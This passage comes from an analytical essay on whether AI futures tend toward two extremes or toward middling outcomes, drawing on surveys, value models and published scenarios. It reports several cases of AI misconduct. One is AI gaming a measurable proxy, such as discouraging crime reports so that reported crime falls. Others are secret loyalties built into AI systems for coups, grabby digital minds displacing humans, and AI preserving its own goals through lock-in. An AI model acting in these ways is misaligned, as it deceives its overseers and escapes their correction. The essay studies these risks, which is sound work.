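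Division among a very large number of groups, though, can make the total more predictable. Suppose a million groups have equal shares, and each independently has a 10% chance of using its share perfectly and otherwise wastes it. The future then almost always achieves between 9.9% and 10.1% of what is physically possible. With the chance of extinction included, the distribution has two sharp peaks with nothing between them. The upper peak would even count as near-best, because 100 on the scale is the 99.99th percentile, which here is about 10.1% of the physical maximum. A typical surviving future therefore scores 99.

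This is a good reply to the view that division always spreads outcomes across the middle. But it doesn't show that nobody can move outcomes away from the two peaks. A successful moral movement before settlement might raise each group's chance from 10% to 12%, which would move the whole upper peak. Like rival AI systems, the groups might also share faults, perhaps because they rely on the same AI advisers.

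### Uncertainty about what is valuable

MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument is that we should be unsure about almost everything in the debate so far. If someone thinks the coin-flip forecast and the even forecast are equally likely to be right, their overall forecast is the average of the two, with a 30% chance of a score below 10, 40% from 10 to 90, and 30% above 90. They would need considerable confidence in Dichotomy to give the middle range almost no probability.

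This argument skips a step, as MacAskill and Assadi admit. If the best futures would be vastly better on the theories that support Dichotomy than on the others, those theories could dominate the average even if they are unlikely. Judging whether they do requires comparing amounts of value across moral theories, and philosophers have no agreed way to do that.

MacAskill and Assadi try several methods, but none makes the best future better on a theory with a reasonable ceiling than on one without. Two of them do make it better if Extremity of the Best is true, but the same reasoning then always lets the most extreme view dominate. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to the view that valorium is a thousand times better than ordinary goods. They can hardly give less than 0.1% to the view that it is a hundred thousand times better, or less than 0.01% to the view that it is ten billion times better.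 Multiplying each chance by its payoff gives 10, then 100, then a million. The products keep growing as the views get more extreme, so the expected value has no limit, as in the St Petersburg game.

*No Easy Eutopia* uses an example to show how much the method of combining moral theories matters. Someone divides their belief equally among three theories. The common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best feasible future under the first theory, which sets no upper limit on value. It is worth 0.8 under each of the other two, which do set a limit. A simple average gives it about 0.53, in the middle of the scale.

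The simple average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important on all three theories. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is a mistake. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect is over a billion times larger than people had thought. Anyone using the simple average would then have had to cut the weight they gave the theory without a ceiling to less than a billionth of what it had been. This is absurd, because size matters on that theory, and discovering a larger universe shouldn't make it less influential.

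They suggest comparing theories on points where the theories agree, such as how bad a given amount of suffering is. With the numbers in their example, this multiplies the weight of the theory without a ceiling by 10,000, and the common-sense utopia falls from 53 to about 0.03. So whether moral uncertainty puts an outcome between the two extremes can depend on how the theories are compared, and nobody knows how to choose the method.

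### Value as a product

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that, without something to push them near the best, most futures that avoid catastrophe would fall far short of it, because one flaw can spoil an otherwise excellent future.

Nearly everyone could miss some of these flaws. A happy civilisation might be far smaller than it should be. It might own digital minds as property, or give them votes and lose whatever is distinctively valuable about human life. It might fill space with blissful machines when what matters is friendship and achievement, or make the opposite mistake. In many of these cases, no option would be great on every reasonable moral view.

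Their toy model treats the value of the future as the product of several factors, each drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. One factor near 0 therefore makes the total value low, even if the others are high. For example, factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.021.

With five factors, the results are:

| Future | Product of the five factors |
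|---|---|
| Average of all futures | 0.03 |
| 75th percentile | 0.034 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.48 |

If the best feasible future is the one at the 99.9th percentile, only about 1.6% of futures reach half its value. The essay uses that percentile for the model but the 99.99th elsewhere. Under the stricter definition, the best feasible future has a value of about 0.64, and about 0.6% of futures reach half of that. On the 100-point scale, 86% of futures score below 10, 14% score from 10 to 90, and about 0.03% score above 90.

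The model therefore has a single peak close to zero and a long thin tail, so few outcomes fall in the middle and few fall near the top. The two-outcome view requires a second peak near the top, and that would require something to raise all five factors together. A civilisation that deliberately raised each factor to 0.95 would reach 0.77, higher than all but a tiny fraction of the random draws.

Multiplying the five factors is also a choice, and averaging them instead would put nearly every future in the middle, between 0.1 and 0.9. Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplication with examples such as someone with a good job, a loving family and severe chronic pain, whose life may be much closer to an average life than to the best one. The boredom example in *Value is Fragile* has the same structure, since comfort is worth nothing there without novelty. But a big house partly makes up for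 a dull job, and Moorhouse and MacAskill don't show that the value of a civilisation is more like the chronic pain case than this one.

The model also helps test Owen Cotton-Barratt's weaker version of Dichotomy, that most harmful lock-ins leave less than 10% of the value (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*). Suppose a lock-in permanently fixes some of the factors at random levels, when people would otherwise have got them exactly right.

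| Factors fixed at random | Chance that less than 10% of the value remains |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 5 | 92% |

So Cotton-Barratt is right about lock-ins that settle many things at once, such as a permanent world regime with an official ideology. The claim looks wrong for narrower lock-ins, such as a bad rule for how long patents last on other planets. The claim is weaker still if people would have got some factors wrong anyway, because then the lock-in destroys less. Cotton-Barratt thought the claim could guide many decisions despite such exceptions.

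### Steering towards a small target

An outcome can be likely even when very few of the possibilities lead to it. Very few possible genomes produce working wings, but flight evolved more than once because natural selection favoured it. *Convergence and Compromise* examines whether anything would similarly steer civilisation towards a near-best future.

The most hopeful possibility is that nearly everyone with power comes to understand what is good and wants to bring it about. People already agree that health, wealth and freedom are worth having, but these are useful for almost any goal, so this agreement is weak evidence of what people would do with unlimited resources. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, whichever way they go, but after a hundred miles a slight difference in direction will leave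 them far apart.

Past moral progress is encouraging, but people judge it by values they inherited from that history, so unsurprisingly history seems to have moved in the right direction. Much of the progress also came from oppressed groups who protested and organised, which neither chickens nor digital minds designed never to complain could do.

Superintelligent advisers could correct many factual and logical mistakes, which would resolve some moral disagreements. But people might not follow the advice. For example, many people would still buy their partner a birthday present even if they learned that, after a million years of reflection, they would give the money to strangers instead. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, and future rulers could do the same with AI.

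Forethought's main argument against widespread convergence is that objective moral truths, if they exist, may be so strange that people who learn them won't want to act on them, and that without such truths people have little to converge on. Even two people who agreed that only pleasure matters might disagree about which of a vast number of possible experiences is most pleasant, and each could regard the other's ideal universe as mostly wasted.

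This also bears on the tension between fragile value and full repair, which goes away if humans would converge with each other but not with a misaligned AI. Forethought thinks that this combination is less likely than it seems. Shared human instincts are too vague to lead everybody to the same tiny target. If people do converge, it is probably because the arguments, or the nature of good experiences, are convincing in themselves, and then aliens and AIs might converge too. (That would help only if they also cared about acting on what they had learned.)

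Compromise is more promising because it doesn't require full agreement. Suppose most people would be content with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while a small minority wants to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. Forethought estimates that humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies. The majority could keep the Milky Way and leave the rest to the minority, and both would get nearly everything they want. In the email to Beckstead, Bostrom also saw promise in aiming for a civilisation that could settle moral questions well where possible and otherwise find mutually beneficial compromises.

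Trade is much less useful when both groups want as much as they can get. If one group values bliss and the other wisdom, they might agree to create minds that have both. But if they worship different gods and each wants every galaxy for its own, they have little to trade. How good the future is then depends mainly on how much the group with the right values controls at the start, which could be any share. In this case, compromise would probably produce a middle outcome.

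Threats could undo the benefits of even a good bargain. A group might extort concessions by threatening to create something the other side thinks is terrible, and sometimes carry out the threat. On views that weigh bad things more heavily than good ones, using even a small share of resources this way could cancel most of the good. Concentrated power is another obstacle, because a handful of rulers may not include anyone with the right values to trade with.

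Forethought also considers whether people could reach a near-best future without anyone aiming at it. Ordinary self-interest has made the world much richer, as when Adam Smith's butcher and baker supply dinner to earn a living. But selfish people have no reason to create extra happy lives that don't benefit them, and might have a reason to create unhappy servants. If only a small share of possible futures are near-best, it would be a remarkable coincidence for self-interest to lead to one of them.

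Forethought reports that MacAskill used to expect surviving civilisations to achieve, on average, under 1% of their potential. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% after considering the arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after further analysis. These figures are averages, so they don't show how likely each outcome is. An average of 8% could mean that outcomes are extreme, with an 8% chance of achieving full potential and a 92% chance of achieving almost none. It could also mean that nearly every surviving civilisation achieves about 8% of its potential.

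## Mediocre and mixed futures, and how likely researchers think they are

The treaty and the immortal dictator are thought experiments about value. Other writers have described middling futures they think could happen, and tried to explain how the world would get there.

### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued that people could lose control of the future even if no AI system ever tried to seize it.

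Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do all this work more cheaply, people lose most of their bargaining power, including the threat of a strike, even if the law doesn't change.

When people lose control in one area, they lose it in others too. Companies that make their money from AI labour can lobby for rules that favour it, and AI systems may by then be producing much of the culture through which people might have objected. This can happen even if nobody wants it. A manager who insists on making every decision may lose business to a rival who leaves the decisions to an AI. Both managers might prefer people to stay in charge, but each has a reason to hand over control.

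Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of the economy shrinks although they may still get richer, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Some made-up figures show how the first could turn into the second:

| Stage | Size of the economy | Share that goes to people | What people get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 100% | 100 |
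| Relative disempowerment | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| Absolute disempowerment | 100,000 | 0.05% | 50 |

In the middle row, people are ten times as rich as today and may see little to complain about. By the last row, they are half as rich as today and no longer have much power to change their situation.

Kulveit and colleagues count the permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe, and the conference version of their paper has "existential risk" in its title. Whether that label fits may depend on where the process stops. The last row is much easier to call a catastrophe than the middle row. If the process stops for good in the middle row, and value is proportional to well-used resources, the future scores about 10 if the AI-run part of the economy produces nothing worthwhile. It could score far more if that part is full of AI systems with good lives.

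*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes these scenarios for combining a gradual loss of human influence with uninterrupted progress in AI. AI needs power grids, chip factories and governments that keep order, and a society where most people had lost their livelihoods might stop providing them. An upheaval could halt the process early, though it could also give power to whoever restored order.

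### Getting what is easy to measure

Paul Christiano described a related process in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). Machine learning works by trial and error, so it is best at achieving things people can measure. It is easier to measure whether customers say they are satisfied than whether a product has made their lives better.

For example, a city might have 1,000 crimes a year, of which residents report 800, and reward an AI for reducing the number of reports. The AI could prevent 100 crimes, which would bring reports down to 720. Or it could make reporting such a nuisance that residents report only half of all crimes, which would bring reports down to 500. The second plan does better by the city's measure without making anyone safer.

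Today someone would probably notice and change the measure. Christiano expected such fixes to work for a while. But as the systems became too complicated for people to follow, the fixes would also rely on AI that pursued measurable goals. Reported crime would keep falling and reported satisfaction rising, and people might never all agree that things had gone wrong.

He called this a slow-rolling catastrophe. (The post also describes a more violent failure, in which some AI systems learn to seek influence and take over during a crisis.) He didn't estimate how much value would be left, which depends on how different goods combine. A world with excellent measured health and income but little truth or friendship is a middle outcome if the values of these goods are added together, but nearly worthless if they are multiplied, like comfort and novelty in the example of the AI with a missing value.

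### Rule by a small group

People who want to seize a country have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines what could happen if AI makes this cooperation unnecessary. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only one person. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that the government later buys. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to out-plan everybody else.

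Davidson and his co-authors focused mainly on how such a coup could happen and how to prevent it, rather than on how good the world would be afterwards. The world afterwards could be almost anything, depending on what the winners want. Greaves gives an oppressive world regime that never falls as one example of an existential catastrophe. A junta that falls after thirty years isn't one, however cruel, unless it does permanent damage. It isn't a middle outcome either, because it doesn't last.

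A small group could also rule fairly well, as the committee does in the good ending of *AI 2027*, where most people become very rich. If the committee kept power forever and never let anyone question its plans, it could produce a comfortable world that scores 30.

### AI as a normal technology

These accounts all assume that AI will become able to replace people in most important roles. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this is the wrong way to picture the next few decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they rejected both utopian and dystopian visions because these treat AI as something like a separate species. They compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but remained tools. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025),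 they added that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

On this view, AI will change society more slowly than it advances in the laboratory, because companies have to turn new methods into products and customers then have to reorganise their work around them. Factory owners took decades to get much benefit from electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Hospitals and courts may adopt AI even more slowly, since their mistakes can ruin lives. If this is right, society has time to notice problems and fix them, and no single system can quickly determine the future.

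By late 2026 there was evidence on both halves of this argument. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. In the same month METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that the length of the tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold every year. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and most of the tasks involve software.

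Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was only 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Mathematics is an almost perfect case for fast progress, because a computer can check a proof and people can use it without reorganising an institution such as a hospital. Most work lacks these advantages. The figures are evidence against the view that superhuman ability in one field would transform the economy within months.

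But the same figures fit the view that an abrupt change is coming. In a hypothetical economy, every product needs many kinds of work in fixed proportions. AI takes over some of the work and does it at no cost, and people spend all their time on the rest.

| Share of work that AI does | Output per hour of human work, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
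| 99% | 100 times |

With no human work left to do, nothing in this simple model limits output except the supply of machines and materials. An economist who looked only at the first row would see a dull year for productivity, whether AI was going to stop at 2% or continue to the end. (Nor can anyone tell from the official figure how much of the 2.1% came from AI.)

For this reason, critics have focused on how far AI's abilities will extend. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argued that the only basic disagreement left is whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, and do it better. If it does, almost by definition, no jobs will remain for people. theahura saw no reason for AI's progress to stop before then, since companies can pay people to record themselves doing a task and train on the recordings. The similarly titled *AI is not normal technology* conceded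 that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. It said the more important question was whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor have stated their position more conditionally as AI has improved. In a keynote lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that their framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example from self-improving AI. He took this possibility seriously, but thought no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everybody out of work.

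In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation to study the bottlenecks that slow AI's effects. They called advanced AI transformative and said adapting to it will require dramatic changes to institutions, but they expected the speed of human and organisational change to limit the pace of AI's effects more than the speed of technical progress. They contrasted this with the view that superintelligence will remove the bottlenecks.

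This debate is mostly about whether AI will transform society. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) distinguishes that question from whether the transformation will be good or bad, which is what the two-outcome view is about. Someone could agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about the next thirty years and still think that any superintelligence that does arrive will bring utopia or extinction. Slow adoption weakens the premise of decisive power because it gives rivals and governments time to respond, but it could still lead to a very good future, a very bad one, or one of the middling worlds that Kulveit and Christiano describe.

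### Five worlds, and a forecast with one peak

*Five Worlds of AI* (2023), by the theoretical computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, sorts possible futures into five scenarios. They borrowed the format from a 1995 paper on five possible worlds in complexity theory.

| World | What happens |
|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | AI soon runs out of steam and disappoints people, rather as nuclear power did |
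| Futurama | AI is as important as the industrial revolution, remains a tool and does much more good than harm |
| AI-Dystopia | The technology is much the same, but it brings mass surveillance, lost jobs and a tiny rich elite |
| Singularia | Self-improving AI systems treat people as benevolent gods would, and provide unlimited abundance |
| Paperclipalypse | Self-improving AI systems are hostile or indifferent to people, and humanity dies out |

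Aaronson and Barak gave no probabilities. They chose extreme cases on purpose and said the real future might mix several worlds or move from one to another.

AI greatly surpasses people in general ability only in the last two of the five worlds, and those two are paradise and extinction. The list is therefore consistent with the two-outcome view, even though the other three worlds are neither. It has the same limitation as *AI as Normal Technology*, because its middle outcomes are all worlds without superintelligence.

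A commenter on the post observed that some people worried about AI are choosing between Futurama and AI-Dystopia while others are choosing between Singularia and Paperclipalypse, so their disagreement is unsurprising. Another said the post left out a world that changes quickly and becomes such a mixture of good and bad that people can't agree whether it is better overall. Aaronson and Barak had partly anticipated this, writing that some people might call a future Futurama while others called the same future AI-Dystopia, just as people today disagree about whether to emphasise falling poverty or persistent inequality.

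In reply to Yudkowsky, Barak also suggested a reason a superintelligence might not go to extremes. People have learned to protect other species partly because they can't predict what they might later need. Barak thought the future would remain uncertain even to very intelligent AI, so a system aiming to survive for a long time would be cautious about destroying anything it couldn't replace. This is some reason to expect survivors, but perhaps not many, since a zoo or a seed bank would satisfy the same caution.

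Lovre, in *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction*, does try to fill the gap between Singularia and Paperclipalypse. Lovre sketched the picture of the future popular on the online forum LessWrong as a curve with one peak near 0% of possible value and another near 100%, then drew a personal forecast with most of the probability spread between them. (Lovre was careful to describe the first curve as a popular simplification rather than the view of any particular thinker.) There were four reasons for the difference:

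- Superintelligence will arrive gradually, and weaker AI will have changed the world by then in ways that probably make it more resilient.
- Intelligence is uneven, so AI could be a superhuman mathematician or scientist without being superhuman at everything.
- Alignment may be fairly easy, but people probably won't use it for anything as ambitious as working out and following what they would want if they knew more and thought faster.
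- Trading with AI systems will be easier than people often suppose.

The first two reasons are objections to decisive power. The third, which seems the most important of the four, is that people could build an aligned superintelligence and still not get full repair from it. Under the fourth, people would have something to live on, though their share could be tiny.

Evidence from 2026 supports the second reason better than the first. AI is proving famous theorems while office work changes much more slowly, which is the sort of unevenness Lovre had in mind. It is harder to tell whether weaker AI has made the world more resilient.

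Lovre expects the future, like the present, to be a compromise among many parties. To improve the compromise, Lovre would like AI that produces beautiful and varied work, AI advisers that don't flatter their users, and much more attention to the welfare of AI systems. These goals would make little sense to someone who thought the only task was to avoid extinction. But Lovre calls the essay's lists "quick and dirty", and drew the curves freehand without basing them on numbers.

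### What AI researchers expect

The largest survey of researchers' estimates is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), conducted in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Most were told to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity.

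The question is older than the survey. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, reports the answers of several much smaller groups in 2012 and 2013. One group had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, and another came from a list of the hundred most cited AI authors. These are the average answers, with the 2023 figures from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the survey's own results page:

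| Respondents | Extremely good | On balance good | More or less neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,704 AI researchers, 2023 | 23% | 29% | 21% | 18% | 9% |
| General-AI conference attendees | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| Most cited AI authors | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |

(The second row adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

The researchers in the 2023 survey gave the two extremes a combined probability of 32%, and the most cited authors gave them 28%. Only the conference attendees gave them more than 50%. People who go to conferences on general AI may understand it better, or the subject may attract people who already expect something dramatic, but we can't tell which from the table.

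Averages like these can misrepresent what individual respondents believe. If half of the respondents gave 50% to "extremely good" and 50% to "extremely bad", and the other half were certain of "more or less neutral", the average would be 50% for neutral and 25% for each extreme. Neutral would appear to be the most likely outcome, although half of the respondents had ruled it out. Conversely, if half were certain of "extremely good" and half were certain of "extremely bad", the average would be split evenly between the two extremes, although each respondent expected only one of them.

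At most 32% of respondents to the 2023 survey could have given probability only to the two extreme outcomes. On average, respondents gave the middle three answers a combined 68%, so 32% could have given them nothing only if everyone else gave them 100%.

Grace and colleagues also found little sign that respondents were split into two opposing camps. In their survey, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes. Of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad ones, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. These figures don't show that the typical respondent has a two-peaked forecast, because someone who gave 5% to each extreme and 90% to the middle would be among the 64%.

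However, 11% of the machine learning researchers surveyed in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) put all of their probability on the two good answers. The paper suggests this might reflect overconfidence.

### Which futures the answers describe

High-level machine intelligence isn't quite superintelligence, so some respondents may have been picturing worlds where machines aren't vastly more capable than people. Grace and colleagues also asked a random subset of the respondents how likely it was that machines would become vastly better than people at all professions. The median answers from the 282 who replied were 10% within two years of high-level machine intelligence and 60% within thirty.

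Suppose there is a 40% chance that superintelligence never follows, and that all of those worlds fall in the middle. They would account for 40 of the 68 percentage points in the middle answers. The other 28 would have to come from the 60% of worlds with superintelligence, so nearly half of those worlds would also fall in the middle. This estimate is rough because it combines a median from 282 respondents with averages from 2,704, but it suggests that many researchers expect middling results even with superintelligence.

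A bigger difficulty is interpreting the five answers. The survey's example of an extremely good outcome is "rapid growth in human flourishing", and its example of an extremely bad one is human extinction. A common-sense utopia near Earth would surely count as extremely good in the survey, but it scores almost zero on the cosmic yardstick. "More or less neutral" seems to mean that the world is about as good as it would have been without advanced AI. That could also score almost zero if humanity could have reached only one star without it.

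Someone who judges futures on a cosmic scale could therefore accept every figure in the table and still count nearly all the outcomes as catastrophes, except for whatever part of the 23% involves filling the galaxies with something wonderful. The survey is good evidence that AI researchers expect middling futures in the everyday sense, but it is almost no evidence about Dichotomy, because no one mentioned the cosmic scale to them.

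### How far to trust the answers

Only 15% of the researchers who received the survey replied, even though the organisers offered $50. Seniority made little difference to the answers. For example, 58% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, compared with 56% of those with over 10,000 citations.

Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When Grace and colleagues asked another group about every occupation instead of every task, the date moved to 2116. The two milestones seem too similar to be 69 years apart.

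They also cite an earlier study in which the public's estimates of existential risk from AI changed by a factor of nearly a million when the researchers asked differently and gave examples of unlikely events. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) gives a factor of 750,000 for one such comparison.

Estimates also depend on who answers. The median AI researcher in 2023 gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer between 40% and 60% among people who had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject at Harvard, before the discussion began. The question was slightly different, and AI had improved a lot in the meantime, but much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend. Similarly,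 Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of forecasters, many of them early in AI careers, three-quarters of whom gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance.

The researchers' record on predictions we can now check is mixed at best. In 2023 they expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. AI solved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in three years. The researchers could still be right about whether the results of AI will be good. But if they expected slow progress to leave plenty of time to adapt, some of the probability they gave to mild outcomes may rest on a mistake.

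### A panel that answers every month

The closest thing to a successor is *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its respondents include AI scientists, economists and other experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests). In the first report, about half of the variation in forecasts came from individuals' own uncertainty and half from disagreement between them. A simple average doesn't distinguish the two. However, the questions were mostly about what AI would do and how widely people would use it, rather than how good the results would be.

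In April and May 2026 the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts gave a 35% chance that AI would be the technology of the century, like electricity. They gave another 35% chance that it would be something bigger, including an 11% chance of a change as large as the arrival of human beings. The scale measures only the size of the change, so a wonderful change and a terrible one of the same size get the same rating. The institute also asked about AI's effect on the United States over twenty years, which 58% of experts, 70% of superforecasters and 42% of the public expected to be positive.

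The panel's most useful answers here compare a slow scenario, where AI is a capable assistant in 2030, with a rapid one, where it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* report the median expert's forecasts from surveys between May and July 2026.

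| Forecast | Recent figure | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million a year | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| Chance by 2100 of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity | | 2% | 10% |

Under rapid progress, the median expert also expects rich economies to be growing at 5% a year in 2050, more than double their recent rate. There is roughly a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Yet most groups expect people's average rating of their own lives, now 5.44 out of 10, to rise only to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040 in either scenario. Some forecasters pointed out that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the pandemic had changed the average much. Others thought the wealth wouldn't be widely shared,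 or that AI would leave people without a sense of purpose.

Together these answers describe a mixed future in which people live longer and have more money, but life is more dangerous, democracy is weaker and people are about as content as they are now. The medians come from separate questions, so individual forecasters may not expect all of it. The life ratings could also stay flat while life got much better, because people may judge their lives against their neighbours' or against their own hopes.

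The experts may also have imagined something much less capable than a superintelligence. Growth of 5% a year would be remarkable for a rich country but far slower than I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would suggest, and the median expert gave only a one-in-ten chance of growth above about 10%. The panel may be underestimating the pace of AI progress, too. In spring 2026, its median expert expected AI to be able to do software tasks that take people 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of the year. While the survey was still open, METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had already reached 3.1 hours.

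None of these scenario forecasts goes past 2100. A world that is rich, unequal and only moderately happy in 2100 may later become much better or much worse, so it counts as a middle outcome only if those conditions last.

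## Whether a middle outcome could last

Defenders of the two-outcome view can accept that the world of 2100 may be rich, unequal and only moderately happy, but argue that such a world would be temporary. They can argue that stronger beings will eventually push people aside if people have lost their power, and that a civilisation still free to improve will eventually do so. In either case, the middling period would be very short compared with the billion years that could follow.

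Suppose a middling world has a 1% chance each century of falling into catastrophe and a 1% chance of becoming near-best, and that either change is permanent. The chance that it is still middling is 13% after a hundred centuries and about two in a billion after a thousand. The world almost certainly ends up at one extreme or the other, even though almost everyone alive in the early centuries lives in a middling world.

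This result assumes that the chance of leaving the middle doesn't shrink too quickly and that the extremes are permanent. A civilisation that swung between good and bad for a billion years would be middling overall, even though no stage of it lasted.

### Why people without power might lose everything

The online essay *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* makes the clearest case for displacement. ("Takeoff" is the transition to superhuman AI.) The author grants many optimistic assumptions: progress is gradual, the first powerful systems are fairly nice, defences stop any system that tries to race ahead, and Earth becomes a protected zone. The main thing the author does not assume is a full solution to alignment. Even with these advantages, the author guesses that most biological humans would die or die out within 10 to 80 years, or have to give up much of their humanity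 to keep up.

The argument has four premises:

1. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify.
2. At least one lineage of them is "grabby", meaning that it spreads as fast as it can.
3. Unclaimed resources eventually run out.
4. No single authority or coalition dominates the rest.

Natural selection then favours lineages that grab resources, because their descendants tend to do the same. Suppose one lineage starts with a millionth of all resources and doubles its holdings every year, while everyone else's grow by 50% a year. After 48 years it owns half of everything, even if the others all remain nice.

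The author found it hard to be nice even in a video game about building factories on an alien planet. The only known oil was under a colony of native creatures, and sparing them meant a long search for another field. Later, other natives kept attacking one of the author's mines, and destroying their small camp would have been much easier. The author held back, but a mind that shows such restraint grows more slowly than one that doesn't. In history, the stronger side often didn't hold back, as when American settlers kept taking land from the people who already lived there.

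Most disagreement will probably be about the fourth premise. The author accepts that superintelligent AIs would probably see the danger, and that an agreement between them to prevent it would solve the problem. But they would have to agree early, because minds that run thousands of times faster than ours could go through many generations in a year, and some of the later ones might care only about growth. They would also need enough power to stop every grabby lineage permanently.

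Anything powerful enough to prevent displacement forever may also be able to keep a mediocre society in place forever, which would weaken the two-outcome view.

Displacement also needn't be the worst outcome, since the minds that replaced us might have good lives. The author doesn't know whether they would be conscious or value anything.

### Why a free civilisation might keep improving

The hopeful half of the reply depends on people converging on what is good, which is doubtful. It also depends on improvements lasting longer than setbacks. A society that frees its slaves can enslave people again, so a defender has to explain what would keep each improvement from being reversed.

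One answer is that a just society has fewer internal enemies, because fewer people have a reason to change it. This is plausible for the kinds of societies we know. Another answer is that AI could protect good institutions once people have built them. But if AI can do that, it can probably protect mediocre institutions too.

### How AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that an outcome could last even though history so far has been full of upheaval. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in one slot. Past rulers couldn't make their rule permanent because they died, couldn't choose their successors' values, and had to cope with new inventions and foreign rivals. Advanced AI could remove all of these obstacles.

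Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman worked out the most detailed version of this argument in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). As Forethought summarises it, a government or alliance that dominated the world could make a constitution permanent in four steps:

1. Build an AI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. Design all military and police systems to obey the constitution, to consult this AI when the meaning is unclear, and to stop anyone from building disloyal systems.
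3. Store copies of the AI in many places.
4. As the working systems learn and change, load the original and use it to check that their goals are still the same.

No past government could do anything like the last step. It would be as if Americans could still settle constitutional disputes by asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant.

Copying also makes accidental loss very unlikely. Suppose there are ten copies, each with a 1% chance of destruction in any year, and the system replaces lost copies at the end of the year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is one in 10^20, which adds up to about one in a hundred billion over a billion years. A war or a shared software flaw could destroy all ten at once, so the real risk would be higher. Exact copying preserves any mistake in the original.

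The first step assumes that people can align a very capable AI with a text of their choice. So this route to a lasting middle needs roughly the same achievement that the two-outcome view expects to bring a near-ideal future. (If alignment fails, an AI could use the same methods to preserve its own goals.)

A middle outcome could last without a dominant power. Two countries could sign a treaty and build their armed forces to obey it, provided each could inspect the other's AI systems well enough to confirm that they were loyal to the treaty. A single country could also lock in its own constitution and keep a stable share of world power.

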